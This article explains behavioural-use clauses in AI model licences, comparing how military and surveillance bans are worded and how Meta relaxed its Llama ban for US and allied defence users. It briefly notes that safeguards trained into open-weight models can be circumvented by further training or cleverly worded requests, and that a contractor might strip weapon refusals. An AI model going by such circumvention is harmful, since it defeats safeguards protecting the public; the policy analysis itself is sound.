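# Military and Surveillance Use Prohibitions in AI Model Licences and Their Relaxation

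## What is a use restriction in an AI model licence?

A use restriction is a term in a licence or contract that forbids certain uses of an AI model. Researchers also call it a behavioural-use clause, because it limits what people do with the model, whereas most licence terms cover copying, credit and payment. Typical restrictions forbid fraud, harassment or the exploitation of children. Many developers have also ruled out weapons work, warfare or surveillance, which states carry out routinely and often lawfully. Since 2024, several of these developers have deleted their military and surveillance prohibitions, made exceptions for governments they favour, or moved to licences with no use restrictions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two of its prohibitions, and by early 2026 it was in open dispute with the Pentagon.

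### Downloaded and hosted models

A trained AI model is in practice a large file of numbers, called model weights, which are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama series, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. Others offer hosted models, keeping the weights on their own servers or a cloud company's and letting customers send requests over a network, as Anthropic does with Claude.

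A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse and shut a user out, but a developer that publishes the weights gives up both abilities. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a safeguards team monitors use, and the company may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of a violation. NTIA, the telecommunications and information agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded in a 2024 report that developers who publish weights can no longer see what end users do and cannot rescind access or moderate use. Deleting the file from a distribution site achieves little once other people hold copies. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, which lets users pass copies directly to one another. Meta confirms in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model. Safeguards trained into a model remain in the published weights,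 but according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, users can get round them with further training or cleverly worded requests.

The same model can be available both as a download and through a hosted service. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer Llama on their clouds. A customer who rents it there depends on a host other than Meta, and that host can end the service.

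### How a licence works

The owner of a copyright, patent or trade secret may exclude other people from using it. In a licence, the owner agrees not to exclude a user who follows certain terms. Software companies already use licences to restrict behaviour, for instance by confining a program to internal use or to named countries. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) proposed that AI developers restrict harmful applications in the same way.

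If a user breaks the terms, the licensor may have a claim for breach of contract or for infringement of the underlying intellectual property, because use outside the terms is use without permission. Drafters can provide for the infringement claim by making compliance a condition of the grant, as BigCode, a project that builds code-generating models, does with its list of restrictions. Meta's Llama licences let the company terminate the agreement for any breach, after which the user must delete the model.

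To enforce a restriction, the licensor has to find out about the breach and then persuade the user to comply, sue, or cut off access if the model is hosted. Contractor and colleagues thought cutting off access was easier than litigation, which is slow and expensive. They also expected some restrictions to work without enforcement, because corporate lawyers read the licence before a company adopts a tool and prefer not to risk a lawsuit. This requires a clause definite enough for a lawyer to interpret. The licence for JSON, a common data format, contains the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil", but Contractor and colleagues note that most users can convince themselves that they are not engaged in evil.

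Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow any use on minimal conditions, chiefly that the user keep the copyright notice. The Open Source Definition, which programmers use to decide what counts as open source, forbids licences from discriminating against any field of endeavour. A model whose licence bans military use is therefore not open source by that definition, even if anyone may download it for free.

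### Four places to put a restriction

A Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, states its restrictions in the licence itself, usually in an attachment at the end. *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, by the RAIL Initiative, the group that promotes these licences, sets two conditions for using the name: the licence must forbid certain applications, and it must require anyone who passes the material on to impose at least the same prohibitions. The licensor may otherwise make a RAIL as closed as they like, for example by allowing only research use or charging a fee. An "Open" RAIL costs nothing and lets people freely use, change and share the material within the restrictions. A final letter shows what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code.

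BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, wrote the first OpenRAIL-M licence in May 2022 for BLOOM, its 176-billion-parameter language model. In August it issued a general version that any developer can attach to a model. Attachment A of that version lists thirteen forbidden uses, the last of which concerns the justice system, law enforcement and immigration. A later variant for image generators such as Stable Diffusion drops two of the thirteen, and another variant is a blank template in which licensors write their own restrictions.

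Meta splits its licence terms between two documents. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants broad rights to use, copy, modify and distribute the model, and does not mention war. One line requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses published on a separate web page. The agreement incorporates that list by reference, so it binds users as if it were part of the licence text. This policy, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, prohibits military and warfare uses. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) uses the same arrangement, and a reader who checks only the licence will miss the military clause in both cases.

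Users of a hosted model never receive a copy of it, and the restrictions are in the terms of service, again usually as an acceptable use policy. Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers in April 2024 and explained that they bind users only because developers write them into a licence or terms of service. Under the version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November 2026, for example, customers may not use the company's services to develop weapons, and they need its review and approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose. Those who break the rules may lose access. The company's changelog lists fourteen entries since February 2021, and customers have to follow whichever version is in force. Outsiders find it hard to judge how strictly companies apply such policies. Klyman reported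 that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced theirs.

A government that wants different terms can negotiate a contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces parts of one that the company reached with the Pentagon in February 2026 for use of its models on classified systems. The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes". This is an "any lawful use" term, which lets the customer do anything the law allows except where the rest of the contract sets a limit. This contract limits use for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the two sides added to the surveillance language on 2 March. OpenAI would supply the models only through the cloud, so it would still run them itself, and it said it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. The company also told the government that it opposed designating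 Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal US finding that a supplier's products endanger national security, which shuts them out of defence systems.

Most such contracts are private. A weapons maker or an intelligence contractor may have negotiated permission to do what the developer's public policy forbids, and Klyman warned that regulators and the public could continue to believe that the public policy applies.

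A company's published principles are none of these four things, because nobody becomes a party to an agreement by reading them. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance or the use of force without appropriate human judgment. It lists contractual usage restrictions as one of several separate safeguards for putting the principles into practice, and it expects to revise the principles as it learns. Principles can, however, become binding through another document. OpenAI now requires national security customers to comply with the prohibitions in the principles as part of its usage policies, so the principles have become terms of service for those customers. Model cards, in which developers describe a model's intended and out-of-scope uses, are also not enforceable contracts, and licences seldom refer to them.

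### How restrictions pass to derivative models

Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them. A company might train an open-weight model further on its own documents and sell the result, called a derivative model, under a new name. A restriction that covered only the original model would therefore be easy to avoid.

OpenRAIL licences define derivatives broadly and require every distributor to repeat the use restrictions. The BigScience licence defines a derivative as any modified version of the model, or any other model trained to perform similarly using the original's weights or outputs. This includes distillation, in which a new model learns by imitating an older one and may contain none of its weights. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include the same use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their agreement with the next user, give notice of them, and provide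 a copy of the licence. Offering the model as an online service counts as distribution. Distributors may set other terms freely, including a price.

RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* gives the example of a company that adapts a model to run a commercial chatbot. The chatbot is a derivative, so the company must include the original restrictions, which also bind its customers, in its commercial licence. The FAQ compares this to copyleft, a requirement in some open-source licences that every modified version carry the original's terms. OpenRAIL uses the same mechanism to prohibit certain uses, whereas copyleft keeps software free for all uses. Therefore, nobody can release a derivative of an OpenRAIL model under an open-source licence.

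Meta's simpler version requires anyone who distributes Llama, a derivative or a product containing either to supply the licence agreement with it. All these schemes depend on each distributor complying with the licence. If a small firm adapts a model, leaves out the restrictions and sells it to a defence contractor, the original developer may never hear of the sale. If a derivative appears on a public platform without its restrictions, the RAIL Initiative advises the licensor to write to the offender first and then ask the platform to take the model down.

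### Why developers began restricting use

The RAIL Initiative dates from 2019. Contractor and colleagues, several of them members of the initiative, circulated their argument in 2020 and published it in 2022. They started from the premise that AI models are unusually easy to repurpose. The same or a similar design, trained on different images, can find cancer in a mammogram, recognise faces, or pick out buildings and people from an unmanned vehicle. A researcher who wants to share the medical tool has few ways to do so while preventing applications "such as large-scale surveillance or the creation of 'fake' media".

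They considered the existing remedies inadequate. Dozens of organisations had published ethical guidelines, but nobody could directly enforce them, and critics suspected them of being "ethics washing", an empty show of virtue. Legislation was enforceable but slow. A developer could also withhold a model, as OpenAI at first did with the full version of its early language model GPT-2, but that kept out well-meaning users too. They saw licensing as a complement to legislation that any developer could use immediately and enforce in court. They acknowledged, however, that an independent programmer with little money would be badly placed to enforce a licence against a large corporation, and that unenforced licences could themselves become ethics washing.

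Some use restrictions were based on a model's technical limitations. One case study drafted a sample clause from IBM's published fact sheet for an object detector, a program that labels things in pictures. The detector did poorly in low light and at low resolution, and its developers had tested it for gender bias but no other kind, so the clause forbade its use in law enforcement, security or surveillance. BigScience also based some of BLOOM's restrictions on the limitations recorded in its model cards. Fixing a defect removes the justification for a ban based on it, but if the licensor objects to surveillance itself, the ban becomes more pressing as the model improves. The wording of a clause seldom shows which kind of reason is behind it.

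The RAIL Initiative advises a user who has fixed the flaw and wants to go ahead to ask the licensor, who can license the model to that user separately with the use allowed. Other developers keep a similar power. Meta invites government agencies and their partners to request, case by case, uses that the Llama terms prohibit. OpenAI may grant specific partners exceptions to its usage policies, and Anthropic may write contracts that tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. A government exception is permission for named governments or their contractors to do what the general terms forbid.

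A use restriction binds the people who receive the model. They must obey the ban and pass it on, and in an OpenRAIL chain they cannot remove it. The developer who wrote the restriction can usually waive it for one customer or leave it out of the next release. The customers most likely to ask for this are the armed forces and police agencies whose conduct the restriction was supposed to limit.

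## Which military and surveillance uses do the clauses forbid?

Military and surveillance clauses differ a great deal from one licence to the next, and some well-known licences have no military clause at all. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, collected 77 clauses from seven licences and sorted them by hand into 22 types. Nearly all the clauses simply ban a use, though a few have caveats. The seven licences were:

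- AI Pubs RAIL, which researchers can attach to published work
- BigScience's OpenRAIL-M
- CodeML OpenRAIL, for models that write code
- the terms of Meta's Llama 2
- the terms of Falcon, another open-weight language model
- the ImpACT licences of AI2 (2024), the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute
- the licence of GRID, a robotics platform

Four of the 22 types come under the heading "Military". Only GRID forbids the "active deployment of weaponry". Llama 2 and ImpACT both forbid building or optimising military weapons, working on nuclear weapons, and conducting or researching military surveillance. ImpACT and GRID forbid real-time biometric identification by police in public places, such as live face recognition. AI Pubs, BigScience, CodeML and Falcon have none of these clauses.

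GRID may have a weapons clause because it deals with robotics. McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had released work under such licences. One of them, a roboticist, said that AI with a physical body needed terms against destroying people or property, which other licences lacked. Developers of language models in 2022 had less reason to consider such terms.

The BigScience licence has no weapons clause, but it restricts police work. It forbids using the model in the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum, and gives the example of predicting that someone will commit fraud or another crime. McDuff and colleagues put this type of clause under "Discrimination", so a reader who looks only at the military rows of their table will miss it. The RAIL Initiative acknowledges that no list of restrictions covers every harmful use, so the lack of a weapons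 clause does not imply approval of weapons work. Even so, an army that used BLOOM to help design a missile would not breach any clause on weapons.

In January 2024, most of the use-restricted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, probably had a police clause and no military one. The researchers counted 174,163 licensed models there. RAIL licences covered 41,700 of them, or 24%, up from 1% in September 2022, and Llama 2's licence covered 3,566. Image generators were the most common kind of model under a RAIL licence because of Stable Diffusion, whose variant of the BigScience licence kept the clause on policing.

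### Police clauses without military clauses, and the reverse

DeepSeek (2023), a Chinese developer, based its model licence on BigScience's and kept whole sentences of the preamble, but it changed the list of forbidden uses. It added "For military use in any way", a use BigScience permits, and left out the clause on justice and law enforcement that bars police forces from using BigScience's model. DeepSeek's licence therefore allows police use, and no item on its list mentions surveillance.

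Two of DeepSeek's general clauses could still affect the police. One forbids generating or disseminating personal information "without due authorization or for unreasonable use". A police force with a warrant would usually comply with this clause. The other forbids any use that harms people based on their behaviour or their "known or predicted personal or personality characteristics". This could cover much predictive policing, though police lawyers would argue that extra attention from officers is not harm.

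AI2 partly restricts use by both armies and police. Its ImpACT licences forbid "military weapons purposes", nuclear weapons work, and "military surveillance, including any research or development relating to military surveillance". An army may still use the model for payroll or medical records. AI2 sorts its models and datasets into low, medium and high risk. The category determines who may redistribute them, but the same uses are forbidden in all three.

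The ImpACT restrictions on police cover only some uses. The biometric clause applies only to "real time" identification in "publicly accessible spaces" for law enforcement. A police force that records a street and searches the footage for faces the next day can argue that this is not real time. The criminal justice clause forbids the "predictive administration" of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum, while BigScience's version lacks the word "predictive". A detective who used a model to transcribe interviews would therefore break BigScience's terms but not ImpACT's, because the work is law enforcement but involves no prediction.

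Some image-model licences forbid much more. The early version of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* forbids "military purposes", "biometric processing", and "purposes of surveillance, including any research or development relating to surveillance". The surveillance clause is almost word for word the same as AI2's but lacks the word "military", so it also covers police cameras, shop security systems and employers who watch staff through their webcams.

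The FLUX restrictions cover both the model and the data it produces. Someone who generates pictures of tanks to train a drone's recognition system would break them, even if the drone never runs FLUX. Another clause, however, lets users put the model's outputs to any purpose, including commercial ones, "except as expressly prohibited herein", and the list that prohibits military purposes also prohibits commercial purposes for the same data. A court would have to decide how much of the permission still applies. Paying for a commercial licence does not necessarily remove the military ban. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms*, which govern paid use of the model on an image-generation service, also forbid military or weapons purposes and surveillance or related research.

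### How often licensors choose a military clause

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, studied what people choose when they can assemble their own licence. The team put a licence generator online on 13 March 2024. Users picked the kind of licence and the material it would cover, received ten mandatory clauses, and could add any of fifteen optional ones. By 16 May 2025, users had made 308 licences, excluding obvious tests.

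One of the mandatory clauses forbids use "For weaponry or warfare", and another covers justice and law enforcement. All 308 licences therefore contain both, but this reveals nothing about what the users wanted. The optional clauses are more informative:

| Optional clause | Share of the 308 licences |
|---|---|
| Intentionally deceiving or misleading people (the most popular) | 25% |
| Building or optimising military weapons, or nuclear weapons work | 17% |
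| Military surveillance, including research into it | 16% |
| Inciting violence or bodily harm (the least popular) | 13% |

McDuff and colleagues suggested that the figures for warfare and injury were low because licensors found it hard to imagine a text generator causing these harms, not because people thought them less serious. They expected clauses against them to become more common as robotics grows.

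The 17% figure probably understates concern about weapons, because the generator's mandatory clauses already ban weaponry and warfare, and a user gains little by adding a ban on military weapons. The surveillance figure is a better guide to concern, because the mandatory clauses cover military surveillance only in part, through a rule against inferring personal information without consent. About half of the users customised their clauses. If those are the users who added clauses, roughly a third of them chose each military option, and only about half chose the most popular clause.

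The team had picked the ten mandatory clauses after analysing existing licences, yet only three of the seven licences in the 2024 study had any weapons clause. A developer who used the generator therefore got stricter military terms than one who adopted BigScience's ready-made licence. In the 2025 count of Hugging Face, almost 650,000 models had licences. Roughly 78,000 of these models (12.1%) had licences with behavioural restrictions, while 61.5% had open-source licences.

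### User, purpose, effect or legal category

A drafter can define a forbidden use by who the user is, what the user intends, what is likely to happen, or whether another law applies. This choice often matters more to what the clause forbids than whether the word "military" appears in it.

Clauses that restrict who may use the software are the simplest to apply. An example from outside AI is woodruff-2002, listed in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences. It bars use in a "military or law enforcement context", which it defines by the organisations and personnel involved, including contractors, subcontractors and research affiliates. A lawyer can decide whether it applies without knowing much about what the software does. However, the clause bars an army hospital from using the software to book appointments and does not cover a hobbyist who arms a drone.

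Edge Impulse's *Responsible AI License*, which covers a platform for building machine learning into small devices, restricts both who uses the platform and what they use it for. It forbids use "by any person or entity for any military purpose", including any project that a military organisation sponsors or pays for. A university study of knee injuries could break this licence because the army funded it. Like several developers in the previous section, the company can waive the ban in writing.

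Most military clauses in AI licences define the forbidden uses by purpose alone. They range from AI2's "military weapons purposes" to the broader "military purposes" of the FLUX licence. DeepSeek's "military use in any way" is wider still, but it is unclear whether "military use" means use by the armed forces or use for a military end. Planning a barracks kitchen's menus with the model would be use by the armed forces but arguably not for a military end, though the words "in any way" favour the broader reading. Purpose is also difficult to prove, because the same translation model may be used in a relief operation and an interrogation, and the input text may look much the same.

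Clauses that forbid uses based on their effects don't need to define who counts as military. A heading in Meta's Llama 4 policy refers to "activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm", which applies equally to a militia, a defence ministry and a factory owner. But none of these texts specifies how directly a use must contribute to harm before it is forbidden. Software that schedules repairs for an army's ammunition trucks makes deaths more likely, but so does software that pays the drivers. Vague drafting in this family of licences has drawn criticism before. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a lawyer's criticism of the BigScience licence, Mitchell (2023) asked whether AI developers wanted to fight abuse or just avoid feeling bad about enabling it.

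Drafters can also borrow definitions from other laws. Meta forbids use for materials or activities subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting weapons and military technology. The ImpACT and FLUX licences both forbid use for purposes that export law prohibits, and mention nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missile technology. AI2's clause on real-time biometrics resembles a ban in the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when AI2 published the licence. Borrowed definitions come with official guidance and case law, but they reflect one government's priorities and change when that government amends its rules.

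Most of the licences contain a general ban on unlawful use, which is the weakest restriction on a state. It forbids war crimes and illegal wiretaps but not surveillance that a legislature has authorised, and a government that wants to do more can often change its own law.

Some developers list the same sensitive uses without banning them. Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO object-detection models, applies "enhanced governance measures" to defence applications, police identification or tracking of individuals, and large-scale or persistent surveillance. A search for the word "military" would find both this policy and DeepSeek's prohibition.

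### Does harmless military work break Llama's policy?

Meta's Llama 4 policy covers military use only within a broader ban on taking part or assisting in activities that risk death or bodily harm, "including use of Llama 4 related to the following" six items. The first item begins "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and then refers to the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Some military uses endanger nobody, such as an air force clerk using Llama to draft a leave policy.

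On a narrow reading, the clerk is free to do so. The heading describes a class of dangerous activities and the list gives examples, so a use that carries no danger falls outside the class, whoever the user is. The rest of the list, which includes regulated substances and the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery", supports this reading. Meta probably did not intend each item as a complete ban, since a pharmacy could then not use Llama to write a leaflet about a prescription drug, and a railway might be barred from using a chatbot to help its drivers read their rosters.

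On a broad reading, Meta has already decided that military uses are dangerous and has listed them so that nobody needs to argue about each case. "Related to" is loose enough to cover a leave policy for airmen, which is related to the military in the ordinary sense. If Meta wanted to forbid only military work that risks injury, the heading would have been enough. The list also includes espionage, most of which injures nobody directly.

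The narrow reading fits the list as a whole better, while the broad one better fits the military item. McDuff and colleagues noted in 2025 that responsible-use clauses remained untested in court. A cautious government lawyer would probably assume the broad reading and ask Meta for permission, while a bolder user could use the ambiguity as an excuse to go ahead without asking.

The 2024 table by McDuff and colleagues puts Llama 2's words about death and bodily harm under "Health", and its military terms under weapons-building and military surveillance. The table does not show that the military terms appear beneath the words about bodily harm, or that Meta's phrase "military, warfare" covers much more than building weapons.

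### Four uses, five texts

The table below applies five of these texts to four uses: an air force summarising aircraft maintenance manuals, a military headquarters ranking targets for air strikes, a police force predicting which people will commit crimes, and a civilian university publishing research on recognising people by their gait (the way they walk). FLUX generates images and could not do all of this, so its row shows how the wording would apply to a model that could.

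| Text | Summarising air-force manuals | Ranking targets | Predicting who will offend | Publishing gait research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Allowed | No weapons clause; general clauses may apply | Forbidden | Allowed |
| AI2 ImpACT | Depends on whether the manual concerns weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, unless it relates to military surveillance |
| DeepSeek 2023 licence | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not named; a general clause on harm may apply | Allowed |
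| Black Forest Labs FLUX.1 [dev] | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear; the licence does not define surveillance | Forbidden |
| Meta Llama 4 policy | Disputed | Forbidden | Allowed if the police have a legal right to the data | Allowed if the university has a legal right to the data |

The texts are most evenly split on the manuals. DeepSeek and Black Forest Labs forbid the work because it is military, whatever equipment the manual covers. The FLUX licence would exclude the air force anyway, because its definition of non-commercial use covers only private individuals, companies testing the model, and charities. AI2's wording depends on whether the work serves a weapons purpose, so it could allow work on a chapter about a transport plane's landing gear but forbid work on one about a fighter's missile racks.

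For Llama, the manuals also raise the ITAR question. ITAR controls technical data, including the documentation needed to maintain a military aircraft on the US control list, so summarising an American fighter's manual involves ITAR material even if the summary is harmless. A European air force doing the same work for a jet built without American parts would be outside that part of the clause, but it would still face the question of whether "military" covers its work. A supporter of the narrow reading could answer that the ITAR item, too, applies only where there is a risk to life.

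Four of the five texts forbid target ranking, which is presumably the use most drafters of military clauses had in mind. A commander bound by AI2's terms would have a weak argument that ranking is analysis and that a separate system fires the missile, because the list exists to direct weapons. If the ranking draws on reconnaissance, the ban on military surveillance applies too. The argument would be stronger against GRID's ban on the "active deployment of weaponry", since staff may compile a target list days before anyone deploys anything.

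BigScience's licence is less restrictive. It forbids unlawful use, which rules out strikes that break the laws of war. It also forbids harming people on the basis of their behaviour or predicted characteristics, a clause that DeepSeek kept. A program that selects individuals as targets from their phone records and associations might well break that clause. The clause doesn't cover a program that ranks bridges and radar stations as targets, and no other item on BigScience's list is about attacking them.

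The pattern is almost reversed for crime prediction, which BigScience and AI2 both name as a prohibited use. Meta's policy has nothing specific about it, and its clause on collecting or inferring sensitive information exempts users who have obtained the legal right to do so, which police forces often have by statute. Under the FLUX terms, whether crime prediction is forbidden depends largely on the method. Scoring people from camera footage is surveillance by any ordinary definition, and it is also biometric processing if the system identifies them by their faces. But a court might not consider it surveillance to score people from old arrest records, since that doesn't involve watching anyone.

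Only the FLUX licence forbids the gait research outright, under both its biometric clause and its ban on surveillance research. Gait recognition can work at a distance and on people who have covered their faces, so it is obviously useful to the police and the military, even when the researchers study patients with Parkinson's disease. AI2's ban on research covers only work that relates to military surveillance. A university could comply with this ban and publish its full method, and an army could build a system from the paper a month later. If the army wrote its own code and trained its own model, AI2's licence would not bind it, because it would never have accepted the licence.

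## How did Meta go from forbidding military use to permitting it?

Meta's research licences in 2022 forbade all military and surveillance use. The company narrowed the surveillance ban in July 2023, when it opened Llama to businesses. In November 2024 it announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, but it left the military ban in Llama's published terms, where it remains. In August 2026 it released a new model, Muse Glimmer, under a permissive licence that lets any military use it.

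### The research licences of 2022 and 2023

Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) covered a large language model that the company offered to researchers. It allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited use for "military purposes or in the service of nuclear technology", for biometric processing, or for surveillance, including research "relating to surveillance". These restrictions also covered derivative models and any data the software produced, and licensees could not help anyone else with a prohibited use. Black Forest Labs later used the same surveillance wording for its FLUX image model.

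The ban on surveillance research was so broad that it would have covered a criminologist testing whether a model could pick out suspicious messages, even if the aim was to show that the method fails.

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which governed the first LLaMA model in 2023, repeated the military, nuclear, surveillance and biometric clauses word for word. It added a paragraph on export control, which forbade any purpose that export law prohibits, including missile technology and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Users also had to promise not to disguise their location. Under both licences, Meta could end a user's rights at any time by giving notice, even if the user had not broken any terms.

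The military clause added little to the other restrictions in these two licences. Even without the clause, a defence contractor could not have built a product on LLaMA, because the licence ruled out "any commercial or production purposes". The clause mainly affected military laboratories and the universities they fund, which could otherwise have argued that their work was non-commercial research.

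### Llama 2 loses the general ban on surveillance

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, dated 18 July 2023, allowed commercial use. Only companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed to ask Meta for a separate licence. With the commercial ban gone, the military clause became the main restriction keeping a company like Lockheed Martin from building on Llama.

Meta also moved the forbidden uses out of the licence and into a separate acceptable use policy. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has nearly the same list as the Llama 2 policy. The table compares the wording over the years.

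| Subject | OPT-175B and first LLaMA licences | Llama 2 and Llama 3 policies | Llama 4 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | "military purposes" forbidden | "Military, warfare" forbidden, under a heading about risks of death or bodily harm | Same as Llama 3 |
| Surveillance | Forbidden, along with related research | No general ban; espionage forbidden | Same as Llama 3 |
| Biometrics | "biometric processing" forbidden | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but the privacy clause covers information about identity |
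| Personal information | Users must obey privacy and biometric laws | Users need the "rights and consents required by applicable laws" | Users need a legal right to the information |
| Weapons and export law | First LLaMA licence only: purposes that export law prohibits | Anything subject to ITAR | ITAR and two US statutes on biological and chemical weapons |

The early licences had forbidden surveillance and had separately required users to obey privacy law. The Llama 2 policy dropped the surveillance ban and kept a version of the privacy rule, which allows users to collect, process or infer sensitive information about people if they have the rights and consents the law requires. A police force that used the first LLaMA model to search seized phones would have broken the licence even with a warrant, whereas a warrant would probably have been enough under the Llama 2 policy.

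Intelligence agencies gained less from the change, because the new policy explicitly forbade espionage. McDuff and colleagues also counted Llama 2 among the licences that forbid military surveillance. The change mainly benefited police forces and private companies, such as a firm selling software that reviews shop-camera footage. Meta may have wanted a licence that businesses could accept, since many ordinary security products involve surveillance.

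The military ban also became less clear. The early licences listed "military purposes" separately, which left little room to argue that harmless military office work was exempt. With Llama 2, Meta put the word "military" under a heading about death and bodily harm, which made that argument possible.

### The announcement of November 2024

On 4 November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defence and national security, and to the companies that support them. Anyone could already download the weights, so in practice Meta was offering permission. Clegg, in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named fourteen partners:

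- the defence contractors Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Leidos
- Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, and Scale AI, which prepares training data and adapts models
- the consultancies Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen and Deloitte
- the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, Databricks and Snowflake

Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Lockheed Martin was using it to write code, analyse data and improve business processes. Amazon and Microsoft were hosting it on secure clouds for sensitive government data. IBM was bringing it to national security agencies that run their own data centres. Scale AI was training Llama further for particular missions, "such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Clegg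 also suggested that language models could help with logistics, cyber defence and tracking terrorist finance.

Some of this work may never have needed an exception. On the narrow reading of Meta's policy, Lockheed Martin could use Llama to improve its business processes. It is less clear that Oracle's project was allowed, because of the ITAR clause. Scale AI's work was banned on any reading, since planning military operations and looking for an enemy's weak points involve planning activities that risk death.

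Clegg's post set no limits on what the agencies could do, even on choosing targets, controlling weapons or watching civilians, and it did not mention the acceptable use policy. It put the responsibility for ethical and lawful use on the countries deploying AI, and referred to principles that the United States and many allies had accepted in the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Meta had previously forbidden military use, but for these users it now relied on governments to restrain themselves.

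### Defense Llama and the airstrike example

On the same day, Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 further trained on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy. The company offered it to US national security users inside controlled government systems. It advertised the model for planning military or intelligence operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities, uses similar to those Clegg had described.

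Later that month The Intercept, an American news site, examined a sample exchange from Scale AI's marketing. A user asks which guided bombs an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while limiting harm to the surroundings, and the model suggests several. Weapons specialists told The Intercept the advice was poor, and one called it worthless. They objected partly to the question, saying that military planners start from the target and the desired effect and would not choose a bomb from so little information. Scale AI replied that the exchange was a hypothetical illustration for a website and did not represent what the deployed model would produce.

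Given Scale AI's reply, the episode is limited evidence of Defense Llama's quality, since outsiders had no access to the real system. But Scale AI chose the example itself, which shows what kind of use it expected customers to want. Advice on which bomb to drop on a building is one of the clearest examples of a use that Meta's written ban covers.

### Which allies may use Llama?

Clegg wrote that Meta wanted to support the security of America and "its closest allies too", without naming them. *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (Assaad, 2024) noted reports that the exception also applied to national security agencies in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. With the United States, these countries make up the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership. In September 2025 Meta extended access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and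 to NATO and European Union institutions.

Meta's other terms limit the extension to Europe. The Llama 4 policy does not license the family's multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, to companies based in the European Union. A French defence contractor would therefore need separate permission from Meta to build on one of these models, even if the military use itself were allowed. The policy does let Europeans use finished products that contain the models, so the French armed forces could still buy such a product from an American contractor.

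Meta's written ban covers military uses of Llama whatever the user's country, but the exceptions Meta has made depend on the country. After the announcements, the British air force could use Llama to plan operations, while the Indian air force would still have to ask for permission.

### The written policy after the announcement

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, five months after Clegg's post, it kept the military ban and added no written exception for any government. The Llama 4 policy also refers to the US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997, and it forbids users to circumvent usage restrictions or other safety measures. Both provisions were already in the Llama 3.2 policy of September 2024, before Clegg's post.

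The rule against circumventing safety measures could also cause trouble for a contractor. The OPT and first LLaMA licences had a similar rule, but the original Llama 3 policy has none. Developers often train chat models to refuse questions about weapons, and a contractor adapting Llama 4 for the military might want to remove those refusals. If the refusals count as safety measures, removing them would break the public policy's circumvention rule even if Meta had waived its ban on military use.

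In August 2026, the Llama 3 policy on Meta's website also still contained the military ban, with no exception. Meta had by then moved the policy to its developer site and updated the web address in the text, but had left the ban unchanged. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, on the same site, still required users to follow the policy. The main public sign of the exception in Meta's guidance to users is an invitation for government agencies and their partners to request permission for prohibited uses case by case.

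This arrangement benefits Meta, which can permit the armed forces it favours to use Llama and still call any other army's use unauthorised, but it is confusing for everyone else. An engineer at a small American defence firm that Clegg did not name would find a post welcoming contractors and a binding policy forbidding the work. The firm's lawyers would have to decide whether the post amounts to permission, which depends on whether an exception outside the licence text has legal force.

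### Did the report on Chinese military use prompt the change?

Three days before Clegg's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on an older Llama model. Despite the timing, Meyer (2024) thought it unlikely that Meta was trying to repair the damage from that report, because the company could hardly have assembled so many partnerships in a couple of days (*Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, *Fortune*).

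Clegg's wording supports Meyer. He wrote that Lockheed Martin "has incorporated" Llama into its systems and that Oracle and Scale AI were already adapting it. At least some of this work must have started before the Reuters report, so Meta had probably decided to allow it, or tolerated it, by then. The partnerships are therefore good evidence that the report did not cause the policy. They are weak evidence about why Meta published on that Monday, because the report could still have led it to bring forward an announcement it was already preparing.

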